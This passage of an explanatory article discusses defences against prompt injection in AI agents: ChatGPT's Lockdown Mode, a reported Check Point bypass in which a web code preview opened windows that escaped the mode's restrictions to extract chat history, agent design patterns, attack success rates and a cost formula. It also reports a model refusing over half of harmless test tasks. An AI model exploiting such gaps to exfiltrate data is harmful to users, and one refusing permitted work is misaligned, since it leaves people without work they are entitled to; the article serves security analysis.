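Fixed rules can have faults too. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that the company first offered to business customers in February and extended to personal accounts in June. The setting removes the third part of the trifecta by turning off features that could carry data out, such as live browsing, agent mode and file downloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that the setting doesn't prevent injections, so planted text could still distort an answer.

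Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system's judgement. He concluded from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against determined data theft. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting was for people at higher risk, for whom losing some features was a worthwhile tradeoff.

Researchers at the security company Check Point then found a way around Lockdown Mode. According to InternetUA's *У ChatGPT знайшли спосіб обходити захист і викрадати історію листування* (2026), the fault was in a feature for previewing web code, which OpenAI had also added in February. The preview could open new windows that bypassed Lockdown Mode's restrictions, and an attacker could use them to extract a user's chat history. The phrase "Without User Interaction" in the title of The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT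 Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) applies only to an older desktop program, since users of the web version first had to click on the preview.

OpenAI fixed the fault on 18 September, and the details became public in early November. The title of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes the problem well. The restrictions covered the routes OpenAI had thought of, but a separate feature opened another. An attack through such a gap may work every time until somebody closes it, whereas an injection against a model usually works only some of the time. But a repair can close the gap completely, while further training usually only makes a model's failures rarer. Companies need to retest their fixed rules whenever a supplier adds a feature.

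### Better design or better models?

Some researchers doubt that training will ever be enough. In a June 2025 paper quoted by Willison, Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six design patterns for safer agents. They consider it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defences rely on current language models. Willison adds that a filter that stops 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the 1% that get through.

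Newer models have weakened the practical case for strict designs. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on that test adding CaMeL would only have reduced the number of tasks it completed. Developers are also relying more on their models. Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default for many users of its programming agent Claude Code, so the agent asks for approval less often. Willison takes this as a sign that Anthropic is very confident in auto mode.

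But the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general immunity. Even for those attacks, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. Attackers who adapt do much better, as Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade did against Claude Fable 5.

Cautious models can also fail harmless tasks by refusing them. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, perhaps because they resembled a security test. But it reportedly completed 69% of tasks without CaMeL, so some of those refusals must have been partial or come from other runs.

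A company can estimate which cost is higher. A strict design pays for itself if the average loss from a successful attack exceeds

(tasks × share of tasks lost × cost of each lost task) / (attacks × success rate without the design)

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a year, each task it fails takes $20 of a person's time to finish, and ten tasks a year contain an attack. Losing 13.4% of the tasks would cost $26,800 a year. If attacks succeed 1.5% of the time, as fixed attacks did against Fable 5, the design saves money only if a successful attack costs more than about $179,000. If they succeed 9.7% of the time, as Shade did per attempt against the same model, the threshold falls to about $28,000.

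The calculation assumes that the design stops every attack, and it leaves out the work of writing policies. It also uses average losses, which are a poor guide if one attack could injure somebody or expose every customer's records. For an assistant that only drafts text for an employee to check, a robust model and good logs may be enough. An agent that can make payments or release private data needs limits that still work when the model fails, and the company may have to accept that the agent will do fewer jobs.
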